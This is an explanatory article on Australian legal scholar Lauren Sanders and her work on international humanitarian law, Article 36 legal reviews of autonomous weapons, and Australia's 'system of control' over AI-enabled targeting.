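# Lauren Sanders on international law, targeting and military AI

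## Lauren Sanders's career and the law she works with

Lauren Sanders is an Australian legal scholar and former full-time Army legal officer. She writes about how the law of war applies to new military technology, above all autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) that helps armed forces choose targets. That law, international humanitarian law (IHL), governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. States wrote most of its targeting rules into a treaty in 1977, with human gunners and pilots in mind. Much of Sanders's work concerns how armed forces can still apply those rules when software does part of the targeting.

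Sanders's views matter most on three disputed questions. The first is whether the legal reviews that governments are supposed to conduct before using new weapons can keep unlawful autonomous systems out of service. The second is whether a human must decide at the moment of a strike, or whether earlier human decisions can be enough. The third is who is accountable when a system causes unlawful harm: the commander, the state, the company that built it, or nobody. Sanders has written on all three, often with co-authors. She generally starts from the view that existing law already covers such systems and that the hard part is working out what it requires.

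### Army service and academic posts

Sanders took her first law degree and a degree in peace and conflict studies at the University of Queensland in Brisbane. According to her University of Queensland profile, she spent twenty years in the Australian Army as a signals (communications) officer and a legal officer. She served in Iraq, Afghanistan and East Timor and on disaster relief operations, advised on domestic counter-terrorism operations, and worked as an assistant Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (ADF), an office that oversees military justice. She received the Conspicuous Service Cross for her work as Command Legal Officer in Special Operations Command. She is still a reserve legal officer and teaches military lawyers.

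Sanders's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Australian National University (ANU) dealt with universal jurisdiction, the principle that any state may try certain grave crimes regardless of where they took place or the nationality of those involved. Her earliest listed conference papers, from 2017 and 2019, covered battlefield evidence and the differences between targeting ISIS and targeting the Taliban. She still writes about accountability, including war crimes prosecutions and arms exports, alongside her work on autonomy.

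Sanders is very probably now an Adjunct Associate Professor at the University of Queensland. The ANU National Security College, where she teaches civil-military relations, lists her under that title. So does the Asia-Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, a Queensland centre concerned with preventing mass atrocities, which employs her as a Research Fellow. Her Queensland profile still lists her as a Senior Research Fellow in the law school, the title she also used in early 2024. The ANU page adds an adjunct senior lectureship at the University of Adelaide, membership of Deakin University's Centre for Protection of Civilians, and directorships of the Justice and Accountability Network Australia and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS).

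### The research group and its successor

Most of Sanders's writing on autonomous weapons grew out of a Queensland research group called Law and the Future of War. The group studies how law "constrains, enables or ignores" technological change in security, particularly autonomous functions in military platforms and weapons, according to the University of Queensland's *Law and the Future of War* page. The group's leader is Rain Liivoja, a law professor and senior fellow of the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, according to the university's *Shaping the laws of autonomous military systems*.

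Sanders's two main co-authors are Liivoja and Damian Copeland. Copeland, like Sanders, is an Army lawyer, and his University of Queensland biography lists service in Iraq, Afghanistan, East Timor, Cambodia and Somalia. He wrote a doctorate on the legal review of autonomous weapons and published a book on the subject in 2024. The three wrote a 2022 journal article on how useful weapons reviews are in addressing concerns about autonomy. Sanders, Liivoja and two other specialists in weapons law, Natalia Jevglevskaja and Netta Goussac, also reported on meetings where experts discussed how such reviews should work.

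Sanders and Simon McKenzie edit the group's podcast, also called *Law and the Future of War*, which interviews specialists in law, technology and military affairs. The law school published it until July 2024, when the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS) took over, according to the institute's page for the podcast. Several of the researchers also moved to APILS. In November 2024 the institute held a webinar to launch Copeland's book, *A functional approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and the announcement listed Sanders, Copeland, Liivoja and Jevglevskaja under the institute's name. Australia's ambassador for arms control gave the opening remarks. APILS has also tried to influence diplomacy directly. In August 2024 it released draft good practices for reviewing autonomous weapons, shortly before a session of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the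 UN body in Geneva where states discuss these weapons.

Sanders has close ties to institutions whose conduct she assesses. She is on the principal writing team for the ADF's manual on the law of armed conflict, and she has been an expert consultant to the United Nations on novel weapons and on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the GGE meets. The Queensland group has received Australian Government money through Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence research centre, according to the Lowy Institute biography of Eve Massingham, another member of the group. Sanders's articles on autonomous weapons carry a notice that the views are personal and not those of the ADF or the government.

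That notice is accurate but incomplete. Sanders does criticise official policy. In *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, Sanders (2024) warned that armed forces could adopt Australia's "system of control" in a "facile way". Australia's 2019 account of that system describes human control as a series of checks over a weapon's life. Still, her career has given her an insider's sense of what is workable. She tends to ask how a military could make a process lawful, whereas an outside critic might ask whether it should have the weapon at all.

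### The rules for an attack

The three main targeting rules are easiest to follow through a single case. Suppose a commander learns that the enemy is keeping artillery shells in a warehouse on the edge of a town. About twenty people work in the bakery next door during the day.

**Distinction** requires the commander to attack only military targets. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, treats an object as a military target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The warehouse qualifies while the shells are inside. If the enemy moved them out last week and has no further military use for the building, it is a civilian object again. The bakery was a civilian object all along. The Protocol also forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the commander may not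 shell the whole district in the hope of hitting the warehouse.

Commanders are rarely certain that a target is lawful. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia addressed this problem when it tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general convicted over the siege of Sarajevo. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, take from that case a standard of "reasonable belief" that a person or object is a lawful target. They return to it in *Holding Autonomy to Account* (2021), on the Lieber Institute's blog Articles of War, where they list some of the clues the tribunal thought relevant: a person's clothing, activity, age and gender, or an object's movement, shape, colour and speed. A camera can register several of these, but it is much harder to judge from them whether a particular person or object is a lawful target.

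**Proportionality** applies once the target is lawful. The commander may not attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is based on what the commander could reasonably foresee, so an unforeseeable death does not by itself make the attack unlawful, and an attack expected to cause excessive harm is still unlawful if by luck nobody is hurt. The treaty does not specify how many civilian deaths destroying the shells could justify. Sanders points out that the calculation is not mathematical or linear, and that the value of a strike changes with the military situation, the time and the place. Destroying the shells on the eve of an enemy offensive brings a greater military advantage than destroying them during a ceasefire. Timing also affects the expected harm, since a strike at noon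 puts twenty bakery workers at risk, while a strike at midnight may not endanger any of them.

**Precautions** are the steps that put the other two rules into practice. Article 57 of the Protocol requires them of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and they must warn civilians where circumstances permit. Here that could mean sending a drone to look again, using a smaller bomb, waiting for nightfall, and aborting if a family is found sheltering in the bakery. What is feasible depends on the time, intelligence and equipment available.

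Words in targeting law such as "reasonable", "feasible" and "excessive" require judgement, and lawyers mostly regard this as a strength, since no treaty could list every situation in advance. The chapter *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes a tension between the law's relative vagueness and AI's need for clear parameters, because somebody has to turn qualitative judgements into quantities before a system can act on them. An engineer who wants a machine to apply the proportionality rule must either put a number on "excessive" or ensure that the machine never has to determine what is excessive. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether such a number is possible and whether avoiding those decisions is realistic.

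### Article 36 and the weapon itself

Distinction, proportionality and precautions govern how people use weapons, so a soldier can break these rules with a lawful weapon such as a rifle. Other rules restrict the weapons themselves. Article 35 of the Protocol forbids weapons and methods of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, IHL also bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and separate treaties ban particular types such as chemical arms. If the commander attacked the warehouse with poison gas, the attack would be unlawful however carefully the staff had chosen the target.

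No general treaty bans autonomous weapons the way gas is banned. Sanders and Copeland write in their Articles of War piece that autonomy in weapons is "not unlawful per se", though they think this leaves open what standards the machines must meet. Those who want stricter limits sometimes invoke the Martens clause, an old provision under which people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" even where no specific treaty rule applies. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself.

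Article 36 connects the rules about weapons with the rules about their use. It requires a state to determine, during the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of any new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", breach the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds the state.

The duty covers study and development, so a state should not wait until a weapon is finished to review it. It also covers acquisition, so a state that buys a weapon abroad has to make its own assessment. "Means or method" includes more than explosive weapons. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" matters most for autonomous weapons, since a system may reliably distinguish a tank from a bus in open desert but not in a smoky street. A reviewer can then approve it for use only in the desert.

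Article 36 prescribes no method of review, sets up no outside body to check the result, and does not require states to publish anything. Articles of War calls weapon reviews "an internal State process". States that never joined the Protocol, including the United States, are not bound by Article 36, although Sanders and Copeland argue that the wider duty to use weapons lawfully requires them to conduct reviews too. They concede that few states have an established review practice. This is a weakness for anyone who wants to rely on reviews. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on AI-enabled targeting, argues that states should have to demonstrate in an explainable and verifiable way that their use of such tools is lawful.

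In an ordinary review, the lawyer examines the weapon and presumes that its human operator will obey the law. The lawyer cannot presume this when an autonomous weapon takes over some of the operator's work, so Sanders and Copeland want reviews to start earlier and continue after the weapon enters service.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Hammerton, in *LAWS Need Laws*, quotes a similar US Defense Department definition, which covers weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Articles of War's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* paraphrases the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) definition as weapons that find, select and attack targets without *meaningful* human intervention.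 The word "meaningful" could make a real difference. If an operator approves every strike within seconds and never looks at the evidence, a human has intervened, but one can doubt that the intervention was meaningful.

An AI decision-support system, by contrast, proposes or ranks targets, or gives other advice, while a human formally decides. In the warehouse case, such a system might search drone footage and intercepted messages, detect lorries arriving at night, and rank the building third on a list of likely ammunition stores. An officer reads the list, may or may not check it, and orders the strike. With an autonomous weapon, the officer might launch a drone with instructions to patrol the edge of the town for two hours and destroy any ammunition lorry it detects. Nobody approves the strike on a particular lorry, because the drone's sensors and software determine whether it is the right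 kind. The drone will not take the bakery into account unless its designers gave it some way to detect it.

The law applies to both officers, but raises a different concern for each. The officer with the list can still verify the target and weigh the harm, but may not really do so, because the software works fast and people tend to trust it. The officer with the drone has to make those judgements before launch, for targets not yet seen. Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues in the Queensland group argue that the law therefore requires users to be reasonably confident about how an autonomous weapon will operate before they deploy it. The treaty does not specify how much confidence is reasonable or who has to supply the evidence for it.

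Decision-support software is the more pressing case in one respect, because armed forces can introduce it with fewer legal and political obstacles. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes AI as already part of intelligence gathering, surveillance, logistics and targeting in militaries around the world. (Zena Assaad has also written with Sanders on military AI.) It is less clear that Article 36 covers such software, since a program that only recommends targets is not a weapon in the everyday sense, and a state has to decide whether to treat it as a means or method of warfare. The two kinds of system are also less distinct than the definitions suggest. The same target-recognition program could be used in either, and a developer could make decision-support software part of an autonomous weapon by connecting it to a munition and removing the need for the officer's approval.

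## Legal review of autonomous weapons before and during use

A state that buys a conventional weapon can review it once, near the end of the purchase. Sanders and Copeland argued in 2020 that this approach is "too narrow" for autonomous weapons.

The traditional method, which the ICRC described in a 2006 guide, has four steps. First, the reviewer confirms that the object needs a review and identifies its normal or expected use. Second, the reviewer checks it against the treaties and customary rules on particular kinds of weapon. Third, the reviewer checks it against the general bans on unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects. Fourth, the reviewer considers other questions of law and policy, including the Martens clause. The process generally ends there unless someone later modifies the weapon. Lawyers disagree about the fourth step. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and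 the Article 36 Legal Review*, reads Article 36 as requiring only a legal assessment, and treats the Martens clause as an aid to interpreting other rules, not as a separate test.

None of these steps covers the choice of a particular target, because with an ordinary weapon a soldier makes that choice. The soldier has legal duties and can stand trial for breaking them, so the reviewer can leave the targeting rules to training, command and the courts. A program cannot stand trial, however, and it will distinguish civilians from fighters only as well as its designers and users have enabled it to.

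### Six questions for the reviewer

Sanders and Copeland propose six questions for a state reviewing an autonomous weapon, the first of which concerns timing. One review is unlikely to be enough, because the weapon may encounter data unlike its test data and engineers may alter its software after it enters service. A legal officer in the field could assess small operational changes, building on earlier reviews. Larger changes, such as adding machine learning, may need analysis at the strategic level of government.

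Next they ask which components need review. When they wrote, the Australian Defence Force and the manufacturer BAE Systems were testing M113 armoured personnel carriers, an old design, modified to operate with or without a crew. A reviewer of such a vehicle should focus on the parts of its operating system that make it autonomous and that bear on IHL rules. The tracks and the radio matter only so far as they enable or restrict those functions. The radio would be important, for example, if it were the only way to call off an attack.

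The third question is how to assess the artificial intelligence. The reviewer identifies each function that involves a legal duty and has specialists test it under the expected conditions. Copeland and another co-author, Luke Reynolds, had suggested testing in stages, from the code to simulations and then physical trials. If the system fails at an early stage, engineers can improve it, or the state can require a human to make the decision instead.

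The example for the fourth question, which legal rules are relevant to the weapon's expected use, is a heavy machine gun. If a soldier fires the gun, the reviewer works through only the four traditional steps. The reviewer does not consider whether the gunner will spare an enemy who surrenders or take constant care to protect civilians, because the law already holds the gunner and the state to those duties. If the same gun is mounted on a system that fires by itself to defend a position, the reviewer has to examine all those rules in detail. Most gunners would understand that a man walking towards them with his hands up is surrendering, but the system can respond correctly only if somebody has given it a way to recognize surrender.

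Sanders and Copeland suggest using a matrix to keep track of the many rules and conditions. One line might cover distinguishing a civilian object from a specific military target. It would record the data the system needs for that task, the light, any obscuration, the distance from sensor to object, and whether the terrain is open or urban. Engineers could use the matrix as a design brief, and testers could add their results to it.

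Fifth, the state decides how well the system must perform each task, and sixth, which functions to prohibit or restrict. A conventional review concludes that a weapon is unlawful, lawful, or lawful with restrictions. Sanders and Copeland expect an autonomous weapon's abilities to vary from task to task. In their hypothetical example, a drone can identify a military target to the required standard from 300 metres, but only from 30 metres if smoke or cloud obscures the target. The reviewer would approve the drone with a restriction, for instance that it may not attack through smoke from more than 30 metres away.

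That restriction would make the drone much less useful. Area varies with the square of distance, so the ground that the drone can reliably assess from one position shrinks to roughly a hundredth. It would also have to fly very close to people who may shoot at it. The restriction works only if the drone detects that smoke has degraded its view, or if a person notices and withdraws its permission to fire. Sanders and Copeland say that "some kind of control mechanism" must be in place but do not specify one. This is a significant gap, since smoke is common in battle.

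### How well the machine must perform

The law requires soldiers to meet a "reasonable belief" standard, which Sanders and Copeland take from the Galić case, not to be infallible. They add that a state might hold a machine to a higher standard on ethical or policy grounds. In their later Articles of War piece, they say the reason could be law as well as policy. They also cite Galić there for a different test, the "reasonable military commander", which the tribunal used to decide whether an attack was disproportionate. The first test concerns questions of fact that testing can help answer, such as whether a lorry is carrying ammunition. The second requires a value judgement about whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

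Human equivalence means that a machine does at least as well as a person would in the same situation. The Articles of War piece calls it "challenging, if not impossible" to determine whether a machine meets this standard, because conflict is so complex and varied. A state would also need to know how often soldiers make mistakes under the same conditions, and it will seldom have good figures.

Testing can show how often a system is right under given conditions, but a good score may not be enough, because the proportion of false alarms also depends on how common real targets are where the system is used. Suppose a drone hunting for ammunition lorries recognizes 98 per cent of them in trials and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian vehicles. On a military supply road where half of 1,000 vehicles are ammunition lorries, it would flag 490 of them and 10 civilian vehicles. Near a town where only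 10 of 1,000 vehicles are ammunition lorries, it would flag about 10 of them and 20 civilian vehicles. About two-thirds of the vehicles flagged near the town would be civilian, and an officer who knew this could hardly have a reasonable belief that any one of them was an ammunition lorry on the drone's evidence alone. This supports Sanders and Copeland's expectation that the standard for distinguishing targets will be higher in a city than in a remote, uninhabited area.

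Test results may also be unreliable for other reasons. Many AI systems are opaque even to their developers, and Buchan warns that a good record nobody can explain may be "more luck than judgement". An enemy can alter the appearance of a school bus so that a system classifies it as a military vehicle. A system that learns in service may no longer behave as it did in the trials. Even if the tests were perfect, someone would have to choose the pass mark. No internationally recognized standard exists, so Sanders and Copeland conclude that each state must work one out from its own legal obligations.

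### Law in the design, and the role of industry

A lawyer who first sees an autonomous weapon when it is nearly finished can do little except approve, restrict or reject it, because by then the engineers have chosen the sensors and training data. In the Articles of War piece, Sanders and Copeland argue that developers should build design criteria into the system for every function that triggers a duty under IHL, and test the system against them. If a drone needs to detect civilians near a target, it is much easier to establish this before engineers decide what its sensors can pick up.

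Private companies own much of the information needed for a legal review, as Goussac and Liivoja discuss in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). A manufacturer may hold extensive performance data that a reviewer could use, but contracts and proprietary claims can restrict access to it. States therefore need to plan how they will obtain the data. Buchan stresses that they cannot simply rely on assurances from the seller or another government that a weapon is lawful.

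A lawyer who has spent years advising on a design may find it hard to reject the result, a drawback of early involvement that Sanders and Copeland do not address in their 2020 article. A state could reduce this risk by assigning the final review to a different lawyer, although few armed forces are likely to have many people who understand both the law and the software.

### The journal article, the expert meetings and the Good Practices

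Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders developed the argument in *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems*, which the University of Queensland lists as a 2022 article in the *Journal of Conflict and Security Law*. Buchan cites the article for its support of review throughout a weapon's life and its examples of conditions a reviewer might attach. For a mortar or artillery piece, the reviewer might advise against attacking military targets close to civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk to them. Buchan also draws on the article for a rule that an autonomous incendiary weapon should attack only structures or unoccupied vehicles, never people.

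Meanwhile, diplomats were becoming more interested in reviews, as Liivoja recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*. States that wanted to ban or restrict autonomous weapons at first distrusted the idea, partly because few governments conduct reviews and fewer publish them. They also noticed that the governments most enthusiastic about reviews opposed any new binding rules. The GGE nonetheless included reviews in its guiding principles, which states endorsed in 2019. In 2023 it agreed by consensus that reviewers should consider a system's technical performance, its intended use, and its possible tasks and types of target.

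Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski, then a law graduate at a Sydney firm, examined what states had told the GGE in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). They read all the written submissions that states made from 2013 to 2023, and some from other participants such as the ICRC and the European Union. They found "little nuance or development" in the positions on legal reviews over that decade. They sorted the material into six themes:

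- the nature of the duty to review
- the standards for reviewing autonomous weapons
- the relationship between reviews and other forms of regulation
- transparency and information sharing
- the modifications that call for another review
- the independence of the reviewers

They drew 18 points for discussion from these themes, which experts meeting in Sydney in March 2023 expanded into 30 "Elements of Possible Good Practice". The study is a useful record of official positions but weaker evidence of what governments do, since a state may describe its procedure to diplomats more favourably than its own reviewers would.

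Copeland chaired the second meeting, held in Sydney in April 2024. Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that experts attended from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They compared national practice and discussed how reviewing a weapon differs from reviewing a method of using it, how to keep autonomous systems secure, and what part industry should play. The report describes the participants as a community of "like-minded States" and acknowledges that legal review is "far from universal". Buchan notes that more than 170 states are party to Additional Protocol I, but that fewer than 20 were known to conduct reviews, according to a 2019 estimate.

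The Australian Government and APILS held a third meeting in Geneva in March 2025. According to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), officials again presented their national practices, and participants also discussed how the ICRC, civil society and academics were supporting reviews. People from APILS, the University of Queensland and a body called Article 36 Legal wrote the report. Sanders has ties to the first two, but it is not confirmed that she was one of the writers.

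The elements from the first meeting were meant to become a finished guide. A year after APILS released its draft, Goussac and Liivoja still described *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons* as forthcoming in a Lieber Institute post, and named Sanders among its developers. No final version appears to have come out since.

The University of Queensland lists a 2025 chapter by Copeland, Philip Sammons and Sanders on the legal review of autonomous swarms and what the law implies for their design. Swarms are groups of machines that coordinate their actions. They make it harder to decide which components need review, because a reviewer who has approved a single drone may still know little about how fifty will behave together. Buchan treats attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones as a method of warfare that itself needs review.

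### Weapons that change in the field

Reviewing a weapon throughout its life is manageable if the weapon changes slowly, but in Ukraine both sides adapt their weapons continually. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, Andrew McKee, a senior US Army lawyer, and Christina Colclough of West Point describe a scenario from a May 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous targeting systems no longer recognize them, and the other side responds with a software update, which its troops may need within hours. If soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, US Army rules invalidate the original legal opinion and require a central office to review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough argue that this system "cannot possibly keep pace".

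They suggest three remedies. Lawyers in combat units could carry out preliminary reviews. Regional commands could approve modifications to a basic system that headquarters has already reviewed, under a stricter definition of a substantial change. Or the central office could set up a fast-track board, with software to help sort the urgent cases.

The first two proposals resemble the field review that Sanders and Copeland outlined in 2020, so their framework allows for rapid changes. But it may not be possible to do such a review properly in the time available. A system that has learned to recognize tanks covered in tyres might also start to flag lorries loaded with tyres. Somebody would have to run trials to find out, and a unit's lawyer is unlikely to have the equipment or the training. Buchan likewise doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge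 to review complex AI on the battlefield.

Buchan also rejects the claim that Article 36 requires continuous review. The article covers "new" weapons, and in his view an existing weapon becomes new only after a material change. A state would have to repeat the review if software that defends its own networks gained the ability to attack an enemy's, but not if engineers made a drone lighter to save fuel. Sanders and Copeland also want the level of scrutiny to depend on the size of the change, which narrows the disagreement in practice. However, someone has to keep monitoring a system that learns in service to know whether it has changed materially. Engineers could do much of that monitoring and call in lawyers when the results shift.

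Sanders's Lieber Institute post with Cavdarski lists among the open problems which modifications need a further review, and where a review ends and ordinary legal advice during operations begins. Buchan quotes a sensible partial answer from participants at the 2023 meeting, who suggested telling commanders and their lawyers the conditions under which the weapon was reviewed, so that they can recognize when those conditions no longer hold. The ICRC was still working on the problem in April 2026, when it brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development*, a notice from Harvard Law School's PILAC programme.

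### Applying rules and making them

In July 2026, Sanders's collaborators Goussac and Liivoja called reviews essential but insufficient in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*. Reviews are essential partly because the law requires them. They also let governments show that their systems can operate lawfully, which matters because military AI has no international verification regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons.

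Goussac and Liivoja strengthen Sanders's position on the legal duty by basing that duty partly on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. Common Article 1 also binds states that never joined Additional Protocol I, and is not limited to new weapons or to the period before a weapon enters service. It therefore offers a basis for continuing review that avoids Buchan's objection about the word "new". Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36.

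Goussac and Liivoja give two kinds of reason why reviews are insufficient. The first concerns the technology. Militaries use AI for a very wide range of tasks, developers keep updating it, its reliability is hard to establish, and companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. Better methods can help with all of these problems. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), for example, Copeland proposes looking at what each function of a system does and whether international law regulates it, so that reviewers can avoid long arguments over whether the whole system counts as a weapon.

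Their second reason is that a review only applies existing law, however good its methods are. A national reviewer cannot settle for other countries how much human involvement the law should require, or which uses of AI should be prohibited. If each state works out its own standards, as the Articles of War piece advises, two governments could follow the same good practices when reviewing the same drone and still reach opposite conclusions. Because reviews are usually secret, outsiders might never learn why.

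Sanders had already conceded part of this. In their 2024 Lieber Institute post, she and Cavdarski deny that reviews are "a panacea" and describe their role as important but limited. They add that states would need reviews even under a new treaty, to determine whether it prohibited a given weapon. Liivoja makes the same point in his Lieber Institute post and calls the choice between reviews and new rules a false one.

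That is a good answer to the claim that reviews are pointless, but the main critics do not make that claim. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), which shares its name with the treaty provision, welcomed better reviews but argued that they could not address the concerns about autonomous weapons on their own. The ICRC (2026) also considers new binding international prohibitions and restrictions an urgent priority. Sanders's published position on whether national reviews are enough by themselves is closer to these critics' view than her long work on improving reviews might suggest.

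## Human control over AI-enabled targeting

In *Bridging the Legal Gap*, an April 2024 article for the law blog Opinio Juris on Australia's "system of control", Sanders argues that humans can control a weapon through a series of decisions made before a strike, and that the law does not always require a person to approve the strike itself. The article is her fullest answer to the question of how much a human must decide once a weapon is in use, which legal reviews cannot settle because most take place long before a strike.

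### Australia's system of control

Australia presented the system to the GGE in a March 2019 working paper. Digital Watch's report on that session, *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), quotes Australia's description of a system that "incrementally builds upon itself", with controls at every stage of design, development, training and use.

The paper also had a diplomatic purpose. A later ADF planning document describes it as part of an attempt to show that existing IHL is sufficient. Devitt and Copeland (2022), in *Australia’s approach to AI governance in security and Defence*, quote Australia's argument that if states uphold existing law there is "no need to implement a specific ban". But in 2015 an Australian Senate committee was not convinced that existing law alone should govern autonomous weapons, and recommended that the government support efforts to regulate them.

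Sanders counts nine stages in the system and notes that they may span decades. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, groups the controls under five headings:

- foundations and design, where laws, social values and government direction shape the technology, and designers settle its functions, intended theatres of use and safeguards
- testing and acceptance, where engineers verify the software, lawyers conduct the Article 36 review and personnel learn to use the system
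- guidance before deployment, where political and military leaders choose the weapon and set its operating parameters
- the decision to deploy, which requires government approval, force planning and further training
- the decision to employ the weapon, which commanders take under rules of engagement and targeting directives

Evaluation after the use of force can cover any of the earlier stages, and the military must keep a record that auditors can follow. Sanders describes this evaluation as a feedback loop that connects all the stages.

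Sanders illustrates the idea with a soldier firing a rifle. A government directed the military to acquire the rifle, testers checked that it works as expected, and reviewers confirmed that its performance meets legal standards. The soldier has learned how to use it and what its limits are, and superiors control when and how the soldier may fire. Someone who looks only at the trigger pull will therefore miss most of the human control. One weakness of the comparison is that all the checks on the rifle lead to a person who can look at the target and decide not to fire, and an autonomous weapon may remove that person.

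### Strikes with no later human decision

Sanders writes that, with appropriate design and deployment controls, a fully autonomous system could carry out lethal strikes in full compliance with IHL "without human intervention past the decision to deploy the system". Her claim is about what the law permits in principle, and she does not say that any existing weapon meets these conditions.

Proportionality is especially hard to apply because the value of a strike and the harm it may cause both change with time and place. Sanders proposes setting a control in advance, during programming or deployment, that bars the system from striking when it cannot adequately assess these factors.

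An officer who launches a drone to destroy ammunition lorries near a town could, for example, limit the mission to two hours, while the estimate of military advantage still holds, and to a stretch of road with no buildings nearby. If a lorry turns off and parks beside a bakery, the drone is not allowed to attack it. A human pilot might have judged that strike proportionate, so the force gives up some lawful attacks for a margin of safety.

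A boundary on a map is fairly easy to enforce, but an instruction to hold fire whenever the harm is unclear is much harder because the drone has to detect its own uncertainty. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports 95 per cent confidence in an enemy truck when it has seen only cardboard cut-outs of wheels. A boundary also does not help if the driver of a targeted truck picks up a civilian family after launch.

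iPRAW, an international panel of experts on regulating autonomous weapons, gave states an example in 2019 that helps to show where advance control might be enough. One system shoots down incoming munitions. Another does the same but also fires back at their source. Humans could control the first through its design and continued supervision. The counterattack requires an understanding of the situation at the source and a legal judgement about it. Sanders's approach looks strong for the first system and much weaker for the second, unless planners already know who is near the launcher.

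Armed forces have already used weapons in this way. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, probably the first such killings. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the area selected for the attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". On Sanders's reasoning, such an attack could be lawful if the commander had good grounds to expect only lawful targets there while the drones were active. But if the choice of area was the only safeguard, nothing would have protected a medic or a soldier trying to surrender. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law governs human decisions and does not adequately cover this kind of warfare. Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for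 new rules* (2026), which summarises the argument, adds that a Russian drone steered by an Nvidia chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

Other scholars, like Sanders, want to look beyond the last moments before a strike. Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown University, considers a focus on those moments "too narrow", according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026). He treats an AI-enabled weapon as a system of people, machines and institutional rules that together produce the outcome.

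Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, also argues for deciding early, because some machines act faster than people can think and others do so little for so long that people stop paying attention. To allow time for careful deliberation, Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients record their wishes about future medical treatment. Commanders, lawyers and engineers would work through scenarios in simulations that run at a human pace. A commander would then sign a directive setting out the authorized missions, the limits and who is responsible for what. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for this. Sanders's position also depends on their predictability, and in 2020 Sanders and Copeland wanted reviewers to restrict systems wherever they could not comply with IHL "predictably and reliably".

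A practical objection to requiring a human in the loop is that it needs a reliable communications link to the weapon, as Deane-Peter Baker, an ethics professor at the University of New South Wales, points out in Powell's *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban*. Jamming often cuts such links in Ukraine, which is one reason armed forces want drones that can finish an attack alone.

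### The blanks in the system

Sanders calls the system of control "imperfect", and two of its weaknesses come from its strengths. It is cheap and familiar because it largely describes how a modern military already buys and uses weapons, but this means an armed force could adopt the name without spending anything on the particular problems of autonomy. The system also spreads legal checks across a weapon's whole life, so the people at each stage may assume that someone else has dealt with the law.

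Her larger concern is that nobody has set the standards. A tester can count how often a bullet hits its target at a given distance. With an autonomous weapon, someone has to decide whether the software interprets sensor data well enough to identify permitted targets, and whether it can abort when another object enters the area the munition would damage. Someone also has to make sure a limit set at one stage still applies at the next.

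Sanders adds that states must decide which rules depend too heavily on context for software to account for them, and which decisions someone has to make in real time. This considerably qualifies her claim about fully autonomous strikes. She accepts that a person may have to make some decisions at the time of the attack, but she does not say which.

Australia has since dealt with part of this. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) require layers of control at every stage of a technology's life. This is much like the system of control, although the document does not use that name. An identifiable "Accountable Officer" must answer for each AI capability and record its risks and limits before handing it to the next officer. On paper, this is a sensible response to the worry about diffused accountability.

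The policy gives much less detail on standards. It requires the Accountable Officer to ensure an appropriate "control model", with examples ranging from a human in the loop to teams of machines working with each other, but does not specify when each is acceptable. A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, concludes that the policy "does not yet define the operational standard". The article describes a scenario in which a commander has ninety seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's AI, and a legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. It proposes a matrix that would set a procedure for each phase of targeting, each tempo and each role the AI might play, but leaves the cells empty. Sanders asked Australia in 2024 to "fill in those blanks", but its published documents still do not fill in most of them.

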